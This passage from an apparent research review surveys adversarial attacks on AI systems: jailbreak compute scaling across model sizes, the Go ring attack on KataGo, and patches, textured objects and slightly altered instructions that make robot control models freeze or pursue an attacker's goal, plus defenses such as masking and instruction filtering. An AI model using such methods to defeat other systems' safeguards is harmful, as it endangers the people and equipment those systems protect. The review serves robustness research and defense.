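| 7 billion | 400 (73%) | 39 (97%) | 23 (94%) |

*Compute to reach 50% success, in trillions of operations, with the success rate after ten steps in parentheses*

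A GCG attack took 20 times as much compute against the largest model as against the smallest, while a template attack took only 2.8 times as much. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that model size protects much better against attacks that need a lot of compute than against those that need little.

Part of the 20-fold increase arises because the attack's compute includes running the victim. Each step of this version of GCG takes about as much compute as 131 runs of the victim, and the largest model takes about 15 times as much compute to run as the smallest. The attack would therefore have needed about 15 times as much compute even if the larger model had been no harder to fool. For templates, the total also includes the judge model that checks each answer, which is the same size for every victim. The success rates after ten steps don't depend on the compute per step. They fell from 99% to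 73% for GCG but only to 94% for templates, so they still support the conclusion, but less strongly.

An attacker will usually choose the method that works with the fewest resources, so the last column matters most for a deployed model. By that measure, making the model 15 times larger did little to improve robustness.

Training mattered more than size in the same experiments. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested one 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, at successive stages of training. Templates broke the original model every time within ten steps. They broke it 50% of the time after it had learned to imitate good answers, 67% after training on people's preferences, and 90% after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The later stages improved the model in other ways but undid much of the resistance it had gained from imitation.

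Reinforcement learning aimed at safety also had mixed effects. PAIR attacks succeeded 75% of the time against a safety-trained version of Qwen3-4B, compared with 98% against the ordinary version. But the success rate of GCG attacks rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this is because the safety training used natural-language prompts, whereas GCG produces strings that look nothing like them.

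### What Go implies for larger models

The Go results are now used to argue that an AI system's average performance is a poor guide to its worst case. A superhuman program can lose to a strategy that beginners can beat, even in a game that ought to favor robustness. Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be even harder to achieve in more open-ended settings.

More training did not make KataGo robust either. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the May 2024 network took nearly twice as much compute to train as the 2022 one, but the bigger-ring attack still beat it in most games.

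However, KataGo may be too small for us to learn much from it about large models. Its 2022 network has 40 blocks of layers, each 256 channels wide, or roughly 47 million weights if every block has the usual two layers. The largest version that either team attacked has roughly 110 million, while the smallest Qwen2.5 model has 500 million. Specialized training and search make KataGo very strong despite its small network. Howe and colleagues found that small models generalized less well from the attacks they had trained on, and KataGo's trouble with new kinds of ring could be an example of this. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

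However, Go is much narrower than language, so a network of 47 million weights may be large for its task. The language results also give no reason to think that size would help without adversarial training, so a bigger KataGo trained only by self-play would probably have the same weakness.

The Go results show that high ability alone does not make an agent robust. They provide much less evidence about whether a large network trained on many attacks would be robust, because nobody has varied the size of a Go network while keeping its training against the ring attack the same. That experiment is possible. It would involve training a new attacker against each network and measuring how fast the compute needed to train the attacker rises with the network's size.

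Results on leading models in 2026 partly support the optimists. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, Gemini 4 Argon resisted prompt injections far more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, a lighter model, against the same attacker. The two models differ in training as well as size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. Argon was also the strongest attacker, even against itself. A new generation of models therefore strengthens both attackers and defenders, and a defender tested only against the previous generation will look safer than it is.

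## Robots that follow language instructions

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a language model adapted to control a robot, so it belongs to both of the groups compared so far. It chooses actions from what it observes, like an Atari agent, and gets its task in words, like a chatbot. An attacker can therefore alter either the scene in front of the robot or the instruction.

### From words to movements

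When someone tells a robot arm to put a cup on a shelf, the model controlling the arm receives this instruction, the current images from one or more cameras, and usually the readings of the sensors in the arm's joints. It outputs a short series of actions. For one arm, an action is typically seven numbers: three for how far the hand moves, three for how it turns, and one for whether the gripper is open. The robot carries out some of these actions, the cameras take new images, and the model runs again with the same instruction.

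Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text, then train it to imitate recorded demonstrations. RDT, which has 1.2 billion parameters, learned from more than a million recordings of many kinds of robot, then from 6,000 recordings of two-armed robots. OpenVLA outputs movements as tokens, as a language model outputs words. RDT and π₀, another widely studied model, start with random numbers and refine them into a movement, much as an image generator produces a picture.

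These models are trained by imitation, without a reward. If they are as fragile as the Atari agents, then reinforcement learning is not necessary for that kind of fragility, as results on image classifiers had already suggested.

### A textured ball

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, designed a texture that makes robots fail when a ball covered in it, 3 cm in radius, lies in their workspace. Using black-box access, they made two slightly different versions of the texture, ran the simulated robot with each, shifted the texture toward the more harmful one, and repeated this for about a week on one A100 chip.

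| Model | Setting | Success without the ball | Success with the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDT | Simulation, tidy table | 57% | 26% |
| RDT | Simulation, clutter and varied lighting | 34% | 2% |
| RDT | Real two-armed robot | 43% | 18% |
| π₀ | Simulation, tidy table | 75% | 36% |
| π₀ | Simulation, clutter and varied lighting | 35% | 2% |
| π₀ | Real two-armed robot | 60% | 28% |

*Averages over 13 tasks in simulation and five on the real robot*

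This attack is limited by the size of the ball and where an attacker could put it, not by an ε. In other respects the attack is harder than on Atari, where most attacks compute a new perturbation for every frame. The ball keeps one texture for the whole run, while the cameras view it from changing distances and angles. Yang and colleagues therefore rotated, rescaled and brightened the texture at random during the search, to find one that works under all these conditions. On a tidy table, π₀'s success rate fell by 40 percentage points when all three cameras could see the ball and by 19 when only one could.

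The ball is really there and the cameras record it correctly, so strictly speaking this is not an observation attack. It is closer to Gleave and colleagues' attack, in which a blocker beat a runner by lying on the ground.

### A patch made from the start of a run

Many visual attacks on robots use a printed patch, a square picture whose pixels the attacker can choose freely. Earlier methods optimized the patch on complete runs of the task, which an attacker might not be able to watch in advance. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) optimized the patch on only the first 10 to 40 frames and kept it fixed for the rest of the run.

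The paper calls the attacker's access gray-box, but the attack uses the model's attention maps and gradients, so it is white-box by the definitions used for the other attacks. The attention maps show which parts of the image the model relies on for the instruction. The attacker places the patch there and optimizes it to draw the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to push the arm toward sharp turns.

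The main tests used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four sets of ten tasks. The attack made OpenVLA fail in an average of 81% of runs with 30 frames to work from, and 59% with ten. Runs can last from 220 to 520 steps, depending on the set. Making a patch took less than a minute. Blurring the images or compressing them as JPEGs lowered the failure rate by no more than two percentage points.

Wang, Han and colleagues tested the patch on a real robot arm by printing it at 18 × 18 cm and mounting it facing the camera. The success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition. They did not test an ordinary picture of the same size, so it is unclear how much of these drops any large, bright picture would have caused.

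A patch made from the opening frames still works hundreds of steps later, which suggests that the weakness does not depend on the details of each frame. Korkmaz found something similar on Atari, where a perturbation computed on one frame could ruin an agent's play for a whole game.

### Steering the robot to a chosen result

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model to make patches that look like ordinary pictures and steer a robot toward an action the attacker chose, such as standing still. A failure rate does not show whether the robot performed that action, because it counts freezing, flailing and dropping an object alike. The paper therefore also measures the share of steps at which the robot performs the chosen action.

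OpenVLA failed in 23.5% of LIBERO runs without a patch, and placing an unaltered picture in view raised this to 39.5%. With an optimized patch, it failed in 86% of runs when the attacker could see only the model's actions, and in every run when the attacker had white-box access. The default black-box search used about 200,000 queries per patch, far more than most attacks on chatbots, but smaller searches also worked fairly well.

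Han and colleagues also tested a printed patch with a real Franka arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into view, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they brought it back. This is good evidence that the patch caused the freezing, but they demonstrated it on only one task and did not report a success rate.

Making a robot arm complete a different task is harder than stopping it, because the arm must reach, grasp, carry and release in the right order. In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues, 2026), the attacker made the arm complete a different task by changing only the wording of the instruction. The altered instruction still had to read like the original and could not mention the attacker's goal. The attacker had query access, meaning they could run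 trial instructions on the robot and record the model's actions.

The search looks for small changes that make the model act as if someone had openly asked for the attacker's goal. It runs the robot with the best candidates and includes the new situations in the next round, because recorded images alone are not enough to test a change. A different first movement leads to situations that never occur under the original instruction.

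An attack counted as successful only if the robot failed at the original task and achieved the attacker's goal. On nine models, the attack succeeded in 83% to 98% of the cases in which the robot could do either task when asked plainly. The successful instructions differed from the originals by an average of 3.4 characters. Small changes in wording also disrupted the original tasks on a real SO-100 arm.

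Puthumanaillam and colleagues traced the effect inside one model, π₀.₅. One word at a time, they restored the model's internal activity to its state under the original instruction. Doing this at the altered word for the destination removed the tendency to act on the attacker's goal, but doing it at most other words had little effect.

Text usually has no equivalent of ε, but here the number of changed characters comes close. A person would read the altered instruction as the original with a typing error, so the right action stays the same. In this respect, the attack resembles a perturbed Pong screen more than a jailbreak.

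The attack is also easier to score than a jailbreak, because a simulator can check where the object ended up. But making a robot fail its task or reach a chosen goal does not necessarily cause harm. For example, an arm that freezes over an empty table is harmless, but it might be dangerous if it were holding a hot pan. These experiments show how much control an attacker can gain, but they did not measure how dangerous the resulting movements were.

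### One patch on five models

An attacker may not have access to the model in a robot. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) optimized a patch with white-box access to one model, FastWAM, and used it unchanged on four others. FastWAM, LaWAM and Cosmos Policy are world action models, which learn both to act and to predict how a scene will develop. The other two are ordinary VLA models. In the simulation, the patch is a 25-cm square that lies flat under an object the robot has to handle.

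| Model | No patch | Random patch | Optimized patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (surrogate) | 96% | 62% | 33% |
| LaWAM | 99% | 92% | 37% |
| Cosmos Policy | 99% | 86% | 39% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96% | 88% | 50% |
| π₀ | 93% | 76% | 26% |

*Task success over 400 runs per model and condition, for one of two versions of the attack*

The column for random patches shows that even an unoptimized pattern reduced FastWAM's success rate by a third. Yang and colleagues did not report a test with a plain ball, so part of the damage they measured may come from having any unfamiliar object in view.

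The optimized patch did far more harm than the random one on every model. It transferred much better than the prompt injections built on Qwen3-4B, which lost nearly all their effect outside the Qwen family. The patch may have transferred better because all five models performed the same simulated tasks and probably learned from the same demonstrations. A robot trained on different tasks might be harder to attack this way.

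Other patches transfer poorly even between tasks for the same model. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026), two patches optimized on one set of LIBERO tasks reduced π₀'s success on that set from 95% to 53% and 72%, but had no effect on a set with different objects.

The patch's position mattered as much as its content. When Liu, Lin and colleagues moved the optimized patch to the middle of the table, the robot's success rate rose to between 51% and 81%, not far from the results for a random patch. When they put it under the second object in two-object tasks, only seven of 300 runs succeeded, but in 90% of the failures the robot still handled the first object correctly. An attacker could thus choose which part of a task fails by moving the patch. The team also reports that printed patches disrupted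 a real robot, but the main paper gives no success rates for that test.

### Defenses and adaptive attacks

Wang, Xu and Li noticed that patches which work across tasks tend to distort how the model represents the robot itself. Some create features that look like a nonexistent second arm, and others suppress the features of the real arm. Their defense uses the joint sensors and the known position of the camera to compute where the arm must appear in the image, then compares this with the arm's position in the model's visual features. If the two positions disagree, the defense hides suspicious parts of the image from the model until the positions match or it reaches a limit.

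With this defense, OpenVLA's success rate under eight attacks rose from at most 10% to between 40% and 75%, and its success rate without an attack hardly changed. A real robot arm completed 19 of 20 trials without a patch, 5 with a patch, and 16 with a patch and the defense.

Wang, Xu and Li also tested an attacker who knew exactly how the defense works and optimized the patch to keep the disagreement small. Patches that escaped detection did about as little harm as random noise. Most defenses of language models did much worse against Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks. But the adaptive attack on the robot defense modified one existing method and was tested on one model and one set of tasks. The defense also does not cover attacks that disguise an object without changing the image of the arm. Testing it against the patch that Liu, Lin and colleagues place under a chosen object would be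 informative.

Robust training also helps, but less. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, trained models to resist attacks on some tasks and transferred the resulting change in the weights to models for other tasks. They report gains under both fixed and adaptive attacks, but also report that the method does not cover some attacks. When a real robot arm was attacked with printed patches, the arm's average success rate rose from 20.3% to 45.8% with this method.

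*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that needs no training. It tries covering or blurring suspicious regions of the image in different ways and keeps the changes that shift the model's attention away from those regions. This raised OpenVLA's success rate under one attack from 0% to 52.9%. The average time per decision doubled to about half a second, but every twentieth step took nearly six seconds, which could be a problem for a robot in motion. The tests used only patches made in advance and included no adaptive attack.

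Only one of these defenses comes with a proof. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of masks arranged so that at least one of them completely covers any patch up to a given size, wherever it is. The method works as follows:

1. Cover part of the image with one mask and compute an action.
2. Add each mask in the set as a second mask, one at a time, and compute the action again.
3. Accept the first action only if all the others are close to it.

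One of the second masks must have hidden the patch, so an accepted action is close to one that the model would have chosen without seeing the patch. This holds against every adaptive attacker whose patch fits within the size limit. It does not guarantee that the robot completes its task, since the model may do badly with parts of the image covered. The method is also slow, since a single decision with nine masks could take about 90 runs of the model.

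None of these visual defenses addresses altered instructions. Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested several filters that clean up instructions before they reach π₀.₅. Correcting the spelling reduced the attack's success rate from 95% to 32%. Replacing each instruction with the nearest one on a list of approved tasks reduced it to 7%, and the robot kept 94% of its normal success rate. The researchers did not adapt the attack to the filters, so both reduced attack success rates may be too low. An approved list also gives up much of the flexibility that makes language instructions useful, so it suits only robots with a fixed set of jobs.
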